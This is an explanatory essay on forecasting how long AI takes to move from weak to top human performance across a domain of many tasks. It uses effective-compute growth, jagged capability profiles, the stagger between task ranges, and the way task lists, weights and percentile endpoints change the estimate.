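# How long AI takes to cross the human skill range in a broad domain made of many tasks

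## Background: the human range of one task and the time needed to cross it

Forecasters often want to know how long AI takes to go from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best. This interval is the time employers, schools and governments have to adapt between the first system that does a job badly and the first that does it better than anyone. For a single task, a rough estimate is the extra computing that separates the two levels divided by the rate at which developers add computing.

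The *human range* of a task is the interval of performance between a stated weak human level and a stated top human level. In translating a business letter from German into English, the weak level could be someone with a year of evening classes, whose version a patient reader can follow. The top level could be the best professional translators, whose version reads as though an English executive had written it. Both ends need stating, because "human level" could mean any point between them, and because moving either end changes how long AI takes to cross the range. For example, AI reaches the top sooner if the top is a competent professional rather than the best in the world.

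### Measuring the range in compute

Quality in translation, chess and bookkeeping can't be measured in a common unit. The tasks can still be compared by the resources a developer needs to get an AI system from one end of the human range to the other. These are usually measured in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that computers carry out while a system learns. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI.

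*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho for the research institute Epoch AI, defines *effective compute* as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The measure includes efficiency because better methods get more out of each operation. A developer who uses 10²³ operations with a method three times as efficient as a reference method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²³. People usually call the efficiency gain "algorithmic progress", though Ho thinks much of it comes from better training data.

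Researchers count effective compute in powers of ten because of how performance responds to it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale of capability, and then compared capability with training compute. They looked inside three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because members of a family share a training recipe. Capability C rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute F:

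C = k · log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, and b is the quality of the methods. A developer who goes from 10²² to 10²³ operations gains as much as one who goes from 10²³ to 10²⁴, even though the second step takes ten times as many additional operations. Each factor of ten is one *order of magnitude*, or OOM. On Ho and colleagues' scale, one OOM is worth about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

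The evidence for the straight line is decent but thin, because the three families include only twelve models and their slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) provides some support using a different measure of capability, the length of the tasks that a system can complete. It reports that the logarithm of that length also rises about linearly with the logarithm of compute, in both the Llama 3.1 and the Qwen 2.5 models.

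Suppose an AI system matches the evening student at an effective compute of 10²² and the best translators at 10²⁴. (These figures are invented; real ones differ from task to task.) The *width* of the task is the number of OOMs between the bottom and the top of its human range, here 24 − 22 = 2. Its *position* is the midpoint of the range in OOMs, here 10²³. Halving the number of operations at the top would instead give 5 × 10²³, which is most of the way up the range in OOMs.

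### The formula for one task

Let effective compute grow by a constant factor g each year, so that after t years the leading developers have E₀ · gᵗ, where E₀ is the amount they started with. Taking logarithms to base ten turns this growth into a steady climb of log g OOMs a year. The crossing begins when effective compute reaches the bottom of the human range and ends when it reaches the top, and the distance between those two points is the width. Therefore:

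crossing time in years = width in OOMs ÷ growth in OOMs per year

The position of the human range determines when AI reaches it but not how long AI takes to cross it, so position does not appear in the formula. AI takes equally long to cross two ranges of equal width, even if it reaches one ten years after the other.

The quality of the methods also cancels, because subtracting the equation for C at the bottom of the range from the one at the top removes b. A better method reduces the compute needed at both ends by the same factor, so the width stays the same. This holds only if new methods help equally at every scale of compute, and Ho cites experiments that cast doubt on this. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If gains keep growing with compute, effective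 compute rises faster for tasks high on the scale than for tasks low on it, and no single growth rate is right for both. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and today's largest runs use a hundred million times as many, so a constant rate remains the sensible starting point.

### How fast effective compute grows

Growth in raw compute is better known than the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same figure. The efficiency gain is much harder to measure because developers rarely publish what they spent on training, and benchmarks saturate before anyone can trace a long trend on them.

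In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the total at about 15 times a year, or 1.2 OOMs. A 2024 study that Ho co-wrote has a central estimate of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which gives the same total when multiplied by the fivefold growth in raw compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a lower total of about 10 times a year. Ho's best guess for efficiency alone was higher in 2026, at tenfold a year, once he included the further training that developers now give a model after its main run. The table combines each efficiency estimate with fivefold growth in raw compute and applies the result to the translation example.

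| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year | OOMs per year | Time to cross a width of 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | (total only) | 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 years |
| Redwood Research | (total only) | 15× | 1.2 | 1.7 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 17.5× | 1.2 | 1.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 30× | 1.5 | 1.4 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 50× | 1.7 | 1.2 years |

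The examples from here on use 1.2 OOMs a year, which includes algorithmic progress. This is within the range implied by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose efficiency gain of 2 to 6 times a year gives a total of 1.0 to 1.5 OOMs. The newer estimates suggest that 1.2 is more likely to be too low than too high, which would make the crossing times somewhat too long. But Ho gives his tenfold guess an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year and says it might change from one day to the next, so it is a weak reason to abandon a mid-range figure. Readers who prefer his figure can multiply every crossing time by 0.7.

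At 1.2 OOMs a year, AI takes 10 months to cross a human range of one OOM, 20 months to cross the translation task's two OOMs, and 30 months to cross three.

Growth in effective compute could also slow. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by 2.5 times a year, half the pace of the largest training runs. Those runs therefore use a rising share of the supply, which cannot continue indefinitely. If raw compute growth slowed to 2.5 times a year and efficiency kept improving threefold, effective compute would grow by about 0.9 OOMs a year, and crossing the human range on the translation task would take 2.3 years.

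The time AI takes to cross the human range depends heavily on the growth rate. The research group AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took over 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level at English draughts, about 20 to get from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, and only 3 to get from an untrained to a trained person's level at sorting the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. According to AI Impacts, programs for the board game Go passed human beginners some time before 1987 and the best player in 2017. Thirty years at today's rate would be 36 OOMs, but Go's range can't be that wide, because the largest training runs in history have used around 10²⁶ operations. Compute grew far more slowly for most of that period, and most game programs relied on hand-written rules and search, with little training to measure. Past crossing times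 are therefore a poor guide to crossing times now. The width of a range in OOMs is a better guide because it doesn't depend on the growth rate.

### Jagged capability profiles

The discussion so far has been about one task, but present-day AI systems do thousands, and their skill varies widely from task to task. A system's *capability profile* is its level on each task in a domain, and the profile is *jagged* when those levels, measured relative to people, differ greatly.

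The word comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The consultants worked on realistic assignments, and some of them, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks related to developing a new product, the consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. The researchers also designed a business case that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, which required combining information from a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the case right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short course in how to use it.

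Both kinds of assignment were ordinary consulting work, and the consultants could not tell from the assignments which kind GPT-4 could handle. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds a "jagged technological frontier". Their experiment measured people working with AI, so it did not measure how the skill of AI working alone varies across tasks.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI, came up with "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. His example was that leading models could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. O'Toole (2026) traced the phrase for the American Dialect Society's mailing list and found that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 consulting study, replied to Karpathy within minutes with a link to the paper. Karpathy then wondered whether he had seen it before. Metz (2026), in *How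 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, reported that many of the weaknesses from 2024 and early 2025 had gone by April 2026. New ones had appeared by then, such as chatbots advising a man to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away when he needed to take his car there.

In his post, as quoted by Metz, Karpathy wrote that some things work extremely well "by human standards" and others fail catastrophically by the same standards. Jaggedness therefore describes a machine's abilities relative to people's. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster than any accountant but cannot hold a conversation, which looks lopsided only because people find conversation easy and long multiplication hard. Measured against a machine's strengths, people would look uneven. In the journal version of the consulting study, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) also define jaggedness relative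 to expectations based on human abilities. Karpathy has since added, in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, that human intelligence is jagged too, in a different way.

A jagged profile is compatible with the finding that a single capability number, rising with compute, predicts test results. Ho and colleagues found that, on benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, this number accounted for about 81% of the variation between models. There were exceptions, such as Claude models, which did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. Still, when a model improves, its scores mostly rise together. If the human range covers different capability levels on different tasks, the same rise in effective compute can carry a system past the best people on one task while it remains below beginners on another.

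Greenblatt expects that even within a single profession, AI may already be far beyond any human at some parts of the work by the time it competes with the top experts. A translator's job, for example, includes letters, contracts, live interpreting and dealing with clients, and each of these tasks has its own human range. If AI takes one or two years to cross the range of each task, how long does it take to cross the range of a domain made of many tasks?

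## Why a domain can take longer to cross than any task in it

A domain takes longer to cross than any of its tasks when AI reaches the tasks' human ranges at different times. Suppose a translator's job has two tasks, writing business letters and live interpreting. As before, AI writes letters as well as the evening student at an effective compute of 10²² and as well as the best translators at 10²⁴. Live interpreting leaves no time for a second draft, so suppose its human range is higher, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷. Each range is two OOMs wide, so AI crosses each in 20 months. But the whole domain runs from the student's letters at 10²² to the best interpreting at 10²⁷, which is five OOMs and takes 50 months. That includes the ten months between the two ranges, when AI writes better letters than any translator but still interprets worse than the student.

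### The span of a domain

Let aᵢ be the base-ten logarithm of the effective compute at which AI reaches the bottom of task i's human range, and bᵢ the logarithm at which it reaches the top. If the crossing of the domain starts when AI enters the first range and ends when it completes the last, then:

span = max(bᵢ) − min(aᵢ)

Here max(bᵢ) is the highest top among the tasks and min(aᵢ) is the lowest bottom. Dividing the span by the growth rate gives the crossing time in years, just as for a single task.

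If all the tasks have the same width w, every top lies w above its bottom, so the highest top is max(aᵢ) + w. Therefore:

span = w + [max(aᵢ) − min(aᵢ)] = width + stagger

The *stagger* is the spread of the tasks' positions, measured here from the lowest to the highest. When the ranges are equally wide, their bottoms are as far apart as their midpoints. The midpoint is 10²³ for letters and 10²⁶ for interpreting, so the stagger is 3 OOMs and the span is 2 + 3 = 5 OOMs.

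The span runs from the lowest bottom to the highest top of the tasks' ranges, so it includes every range and can't be shorter than the widest one. It equals the widest range only when that range contains all the others. For example, if the human range for dealing with clients runs from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, it contains the range for letters. A job made of those two tasks then takes four OOMs to cross, the same as dealing with clients alone.

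When neither of two ranges contains the other, their combined span is the average of their widths plus the distance between their midpoints. If two tasks have equal widths, any difference in their midpoints lengthens the crossing. A narrow task lengthens it only if its range extends past one end of the wide task's range. Letters would have to move more than one order of magnitude up or down the scale to lengthen the crossing of the job that combines them with clients.

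The span for a domain depends on at most two of its tasks, the one where AI first enters the human range and the one where it is last to finish crossing it. Adding a task can lengthen the span but never shorten it. Dividing the same work into smaller tasks also tends to lengthen it, because most tasks have easier and harder parts. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, where a model answers one question correctly but gets a similar-looking one wrong. If a forecaster counted every hole as a task, the span would not end until the last hole closed. One obscure task can therefore add years to the span, though some other rules for combining tasks avoid this lengthening.

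### Grace's argument and Alexander's sub-abilities

The idea arose in a debate about how quickly AI would pass through the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with that between a mouse and the idiot. AI that reached the idiot's level might therefore reach Einstein's almost at once.

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Katja Grace noted that backgammon programs took about two decades to get from beginner to superhuman play, and chess programs took about four. She then argued that if an AI has many skills, and each moves gradually through the human range at a different time, its general performance probably won't change much faster than the individual skills do. She concluded that AI would need some time to get from minimum-wage work to AI research.

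Grace's claim is weaker than the formula allows. If a domain's crossing runs from the first task entered to the last one completed, it takes at least as long as the longest crossing for any single task, and usually longer. But Grace was unsure that general AI would resemble game programs. It might depend more on better algorithms or more data than on hardware, and it might gain more from each increase in hardware. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points (the unit of chess ratings) each time their hardware doubled, whereas her very rough estimate for doubling the size of a human brain was 300. That is a large difference, since a player who is 200 points ahead of an opponent can expect to score about 76% against them. If AI gained that much from extra hardware, the range for each task would be narrower.

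Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* offers "widely varying sub-abilities" as one possible explanation for the slow crossings. Alexander thought self-driving cars were already much better than people at judging distances, reacting quickly and not getting lost, but much worse at coping with ice or with animals running into the road. Such a car might spend years within the human range for driving overall while hardly any of its individual skills were at a human level.

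Alexander doubted that this was enough. He found it surprising that the average of skills far above the human range and skills far below it would fall inside the range so often. Several readers replied that people only notice the cases where it does. One of them, alexsloat, pointed out that nobody holds contests between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters. Another, Kaj Sotala, cited arithmetic, where machines overtook people so quickly that the profession of human "computer" vanished and nobody graphed the progress. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, a 2025 essay on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, explains why chess was a closer contest. The game has strategic patterns that human brains handle fairly well, but it also rewards searching through thousands of possible continuations, which human brains do badly.

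Selection explains why the known contests are close, but it doesn't obviously explain why they stay close for decades, as a reader called Eponymous objected. Part of the answer is that selection also favours slow crossings. Suppose half of all tasks take AI one year to cross and the other half take nine, with starting dates spread evenly. At any moment, nine out of ten tasks being crossed will be slow ones. Someone who studied only the tasks being crossed at that moment would estimate an average of 8.2 years, when the true average is five. Famous examples therefore exaggerate how long a typical task takes, but the slow crossings did happen and still need explaining.

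### How much sub-abilities explain in chess and Go

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years from beginner to superhuman play. According to a diagram that cites no source, a program, probably Alex Bernstein's, played at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, in 1957. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, passing Garry Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating at the time. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not show that it deserved a higher rating than his. Go took more than 30 years to cross, and its starting date is also uncertain. The early figures are informed guesses, because Go programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

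Chess programs had uneven sub-abilities. In the early 1990s, in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, Benn and Kopec gave six commercial programs 12 positions that tested tactics and 12 that tested strategy, mainly the handling of pawns. The programs solved between 7 and 12 of the tactical positions but only between 3 and 5 of the strategic ones. One of them, M.Chess, solved every tactical position and just three strategic ones, and its total corresponded to a rating of about 2300, the level of a human master. This resembles Alexander's self-driving car. The test is small, however, and because Benn and Kopec gave no separate human scores for the two halves, the strategic positions may simply have been harder for everyone.

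Chess programs still had some weaknesses after they had crossed the human range. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* describes a position, publicised by the Penrose Institute, in which Black can move only his bishops. An average player can see that White will draw by moving the king back and forth, but chess programs evaluated the position as if Black were 25 to 31 pawns ahead. ChessBase didn't find the experiment compelling, and positions like this hardly ever affect a game. But the 49 years are based on the rating of a program's play as a whole, so the time from when the first chess skill entered the human range to when the last one crossed it must be longer.

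Slow growth in hardware is a rival explanation, and it accounts for more of the 49 years. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that the computing power used by chess programs during play grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 OOMs, and that each OOM went with a gain of 242 Elo points. Over 49 years, that growth comes to about seven OOMs, which correspond to about 1,700 of the 2,050 points between the beginner's rating and Kasparov's. Some of that gain came from software improvements over the same years. Computing power used in play is different from training compute, but the same arithmetic applies. At 1.2 OOMs a year, seven OOMs would take about six years.

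Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used by Go programs had doubled every year since 1990, which is 0.3 OOMs a year, or nine OOMs over thirty years. Go programs therefore seem to have covered a greater distance than chess programs in no more time, because their computing power grew twice as fast. But computing power explains 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs and only 49% in Go, where a new search method brought a sudden improvement in 2006.

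A game's sub-abilities can affect how many OOMs AI must gain to cross the human range, but not how quickly programmers gain them. Suppose tactics and strategy each had a human range of 3.5 OOMs, and one range began where the other ended. Together they would span the seven OOMs seen in chess. If the two ranges had coincided instead, the crossing would still have taken 25 years at 0.14 OOMs a year. We don't know whether the seven OOMs really divide this way, because a wide range for every part of the game would produce the same total.

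Hardware growth was slower still in most other branches of AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that the power available to a single AI program stayed at around one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Slow crossings in other fields during those decades are therefore very weak evidence that the human skill range is wide or that sub-abilities are uneven.

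### Why human ranges lie at different levels of compute

Evolution is the oldest explanation for stagger. Moravec pictured human skills as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. People are best at the skills that mattered for survival over a very long time, so machines need the most computing power to match those skills. He estimated that imitating the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), while a person doing general calculation manages less than a millionth of one MIPS, a difference of 14 OOMs between two uses of the same brain. His figures are for running a program, so they don't directly measure stagger in training compute, but they suggest how far apart two human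 ranges could be.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argued that evolution refines a skill only if the skill is old and improving it greatly helps survival or reproduction. Age alone doesn't make a skill hard to match, since communication is also old and yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil also expected heavily refined skills to vary little between people, because selection has removed most of the weak performers. If that is right, AI should tend to master a task earlier when the best people are far better at it than the median person with the same training. He called this speculative and offered it as one signal among many.

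AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the claim that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as deciphering lost scripts. If they leave out those two groups, the remaining tasks will seem to confirm the claim whether or not it is true. Computer vision was a favourite example of a skill that is hard for machines until deep learning transformed it in about 2012. The criticism is a good reason not to rely on evolution alone to predict the order in which AI will master tasks. It is a weaker objection to the idea of stagger, which requires only that positions differ, not that they follow a particular order.

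AI also masters tasks at different times because some have more training data than others. Erdil expected software engineering to be among the earlier tasks AI would master because programmers have put so much of their code online. There are far fewer good examples of research to learn from, and fewer still of management. A system with little data needs more compute or a better method to reach the same level. These differences in timing can change, since developers can pay people to produce examples or generate them by machine.

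Tasks also differ in how easily a developer can check an answer. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argued that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI on that task. He listed five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. Packing eleven hexagons into the smallest possible larger one meets all five, while testing whether a new diet improves health meets hardly any, because the results take years and depend on much else besides the diet. Wei therefore expected AI to be much better at tasks that are easy to verify than at other tasks. Developers can make a task easier to verify by preparing a check in advance, for instance by writing tests that software has to pass.

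Long tasks tend to lie higher on the scale than short ones. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that AI agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, finishes a ten-step task 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. So a system could match a professional on every part of a job and still fail to complete the whole job.

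Systems can manage much longer tasks in some kinds of work than in others, so length alone doesn't determine which tasks they can do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that leading systems could complete software and reasoning tasks that take people from 50 minutes to more than 200. When operating a computer by looking at its screen, they could only complete tasks 40 to 100 times shorter. METR considers the result for any one benchmark noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

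Finally, one missing ability can keep an AI from doing well at many tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly failed at a task involving chess endgames. It was superhuman at writing code and had already loaded software that could check whether its positions were legal, but it didn't switch to using it. The paper attributes the failure to weak metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking. People often notice a weakness and work around it. A system that can't do this will stay at or below the bottom of the human range on such tasks, even when it has the other skills they need.

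## Choosing the tasks, their weights and the endpoints

The crossing time of a domain depends on which tasks a forecaster includes, how finely they divide the work, how much each task counts and which people AI has to match. Different choices can change the answer by years, even for the same AI systems.

### Abilities, skills or uses

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of task list: lists of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning; lists of practical skills, such as writing and coding; and lists of the tasks people give to AI systems.

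Lists of cognitive abilities usually have only ten to twenty entries. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of work on human test results. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities it lists are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. To test memory storage, for example, an examiner might ask about the main conflict in a film the system watched the previous weekend.

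*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists a different ten abilities: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Mathematics has no separate entry, and neither does speed, because speed depends partly on hardware. If metacognition were the last ability AI mastered, a forecaster using this list would put the end of the crossing later than one using Hendrycks and colleagues' list, which omits it.

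The main weakness of both lists is that nobody yet knows how well these abilities predict performance at work. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but say researchers still have to demonstrate such links. We therefore can't assume that a crossing time for ten abilities also applies to a job.

Practical skills are closer to the job. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, covers about a thousand occupations and divides their work into 332 intermediate activities, 2,087 detailed activities or 18,838 task statements. Morris and colleagues point out that a list like this can be too long to test, while any shorter selection may be somewhat arbitrary. One way to shorten the list is to leave out the tasks that O*NET's *Task Statements* file marks as supplemental, which are those with a relevance rating below 67% or an importance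 rating below 3. This shortens the domain's span if one of the omitted tasks is the first or last that AI masters. Jobs also change as employers adopt AI, so the list may be out of date before AI finishes crossing the human range.

Records of what people use AI for have a worse problem, because people mostly give AI the work it can already do. Suppose translation agencies use AI for letters but not for live interpreting, because it interprets badly. Interpreting is then left off the list, and the span of the translator's job falls from five OOMs to two. Morris and colleagues call this kind of framework "lagging". It can help policymakers see where AI is having an effect now, but it is a poor basis for estimating how long a crossing will take. For questions about employment, an occupational list is the best of the three.

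### How finely to divide the work

An occupational list can have hundreds of entries or thousands, and the choice affects the span. Suppose the positions of the tasks follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation s. About two thirds of the tasks then lie within s of the average position. The more tasks there are, the more likely it is that one of them lies far out in either direction, so the expected distance from the lowest to the highest grows. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives 3.1s for 10 tasks and 5.0s for 100. SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* gives 6.5s for 1,000. For large numbers of tasks, Cook provides an approximation:

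expected distance ≈ 2s · Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375) / (n + 0.25))

Here n is the number of tasks, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations from the average. This distance is the stagger, and adding the width gives the span. The table shows the results for task lists of several lengths, including the three levels of the occupational database. It assumes a width of two OOMs, an s of one OOM (an invented figure) and growth of 1.2 OOMs a year.

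| Number of tasks | Expected stagger | Span from first to last | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 OOMs | 5.1 OOMs | 4.2 years |
| 100 | 5.0 OOMs | 7.0 OOMs | 5.8 years |
| 332 (intermediate activities) | 5.8 OOMs | 7.8 OOMs | 6.5 years |
| 1,000 | 6.5 OOMs | 8.5 OOMs | 7.1 years |
| 2,087 (detailed activities) | 6.9 OOMs | 8.9 OOMs | 7.4 years |
| 18,838 (task statements) | 8.0 OOMs | 10.0 OOMs | 8.3 years |

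Going from 10 tasks to 18,838 almost doubles the crossing time, although the work and the AI are the same.

Something similar happens with real systems. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, on each of their ten abilities. GPT-4 got full marks on none of them, and GPT-5 got full marks on two (mathematics, and reading and writing). But GPT-4 already had full marks on some parts of these abilities, namely arithmetic, writing and common sense. Someone looking for the first ability that AI mastered would therefore choose 2025 using the ten abilities, and 2023 or earlier using their parts.

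The figures in the table are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. They assume that the tasks' positions are independent, but similar tasks probably lie close together. If AI learns to translate contracts for houses and contracts for flats at almost the same time, counting them separately adds almost nothing to the span. But the parts of a divided task can also differ in difficulty, which increases s. The real distribution may also have more or fewer extreme tasks than a bell curve.

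### Percentile endpoints

A forecaster can avoid most of this problem by ignoring the extremes. Instead of counting from the first task to the last, the crossing can start when AI has entered the human range on 10% of tasks and end when it has reached the top on 90%. On a bell curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28s below and above the average. If m is the average position and w the width of each range, then:

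start = m − 1.28s − w/2

end = m + 1.28s + w/2

span = end − start = w + 2.56s

The number of tasks doesn't systematically change the span or the crossing time. With the figures used in the table, the span is 4.6 orders of magnitude and the crossing takes 3.8 years, whether the list has a hundred tasks or ten thousand, though a short list can give a higher or lower figure by chance.

The drawback is that these endpoints leave out a tenth of the tasks at each end. In the full list of task statements, the last tenth is almost 1,900 tasks, and they may be the ones that keep people in their jobs. If an AI system can do 90% of a translator's tasks but can't be trusted to deal with clients, the agency still needs someone to do that. The earliest tenth matters too, because it gives employers and governments their first warning. Percentile endpoints are therefore better for estimating when most of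 the work will change than when AI could do all of it alone. Using the 1st and 99th percentiles leaves out less and raises the stagger to 4.65s, but the result then depends on the far ends of the distribution, which forecasters know least about.

Some existing definitions of success leave out the hardest tasks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes ten tasks proposed by the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would accept success at eight of them as strong evidence of general intelligence. If the ten tasks' positions follow a bell curve, the eighth-easiest lies on average 0.88s below the hardest. With an s of one OOM, AI would meet the standard about nine months before it could do all ten. Tom Davidson, who forecasts AI progress, measures from 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, so his interval excludes the easiest tasks but includes the hardest.

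Public claims about AI don't always include an endpoint. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thought it had. The AGI Society noted that neither specified a test or a threshold.

### How much each task counts

When a span runs from the first task to the last, those two tasks alone set its length, so weights have no effect unless a weight of zero removes one of them from the list. Weights matter a great deal when the endpoints are percentiles.

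Suppose a translator's job consists of letters, contracts and live interpreting, and AI reaches the top human level on them at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, respectively. A forecaster wants to know when AI will match the best people on at least half of the job. If she weights the three tasks equally, the answer is 10²⁵, when AI has mastered two of them. If she weights them by working time and letters take 60% of the hours, the answer is 10²⁴. If she weights them by income and interpreting brings in 60% of it, the answer is 10²⁷. The difference between weighting by hours and by income is three OOMs, or two and a half years.

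The occupational database's *Task Ratings* file rates the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations, so a forecaster can weight tasks by how often people do them. Weighting by economic value also requires data on pay and how many people do each job. It suits a forecast of AI's effect on the economy, although AI may lower the price of the tasks it can do well.

Weighting by time also makes the results less sensitive to how someone divides the tasks. If they divide interpreting into five tasks and leave letters as one, equal weights make interpreting count five times as much as letters. With time weights, the five parts share the original hours, so interpreting counts for as much as before. The percentiles then stay the same, provided the parts lie at about the same position.

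Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of the ten abilities a weight of 10%, to favour breadth, and added up the marks. The table shows each ability's mark out of ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
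| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The totals depend heavily on the weights. If only the first three abilities counted, GPT-4 would score 60% and GPT-5 97%, so AI would seem to have almost finished. If only speed and the two kinds of long-term memory counted, both models would score 23%, and AI would seem to have made no progress in two years. Nobody proposes weights that extreme, but Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly notes that the ten abilities come from an established theory that AI researchers can't revise, but the weights and the method of combining the marks are still a matter of choice.

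Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because they treat different failures as equally serious. A system with no long-term memory storage loses ten points, and so does one with no speed. Reynolds doubts that a system deserves to be called generally intelligent if it can't retain anything between sessions, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and 0% on memory storage, which they compare to amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole capability profile alongside the total score.

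A larger weight for memory storage would solve only part of this. Raising it from 10% to 30% and shrinking the others in proportion would lower GPT-4's total to 21% and GPT-5's to 44%. GPT-5's total would still be about twice GPT-4's, because both models score zero on memory storage. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains more generally that tests with equal weights contribute unequally to a total if scores vary more on some than on others. On-the-spot reasoning and memory storage currently each have a weight of 10%, but reasoning accounts for seven points of the 30-point gap between the two models and memory storage for none.

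The totals also can't be turned directly into a crossing time. The scale runs from no marks to full marks and doesn't mark a weak human level, so it gives an end for the crossing but no start. GPT-5's score of 57% is a share of the marks, not the percentage of people it outperforms or the share of the distance AI has covered in compute. Extending the trend doesn't work either, because all 30 points that GPT-5 gained on GPT-4 came from seven abilities. If those seven reached full marks and the other three stayed where they were, the total would stop at 77%, whereas simply extending the trend would put it at 100% in about three years. Hendrycks and colleagues also didn't intend the score to predict automation, since they tested general abilities and left out specialised professional knowledge. As of August 2026, their website gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

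### Which people AI has to match

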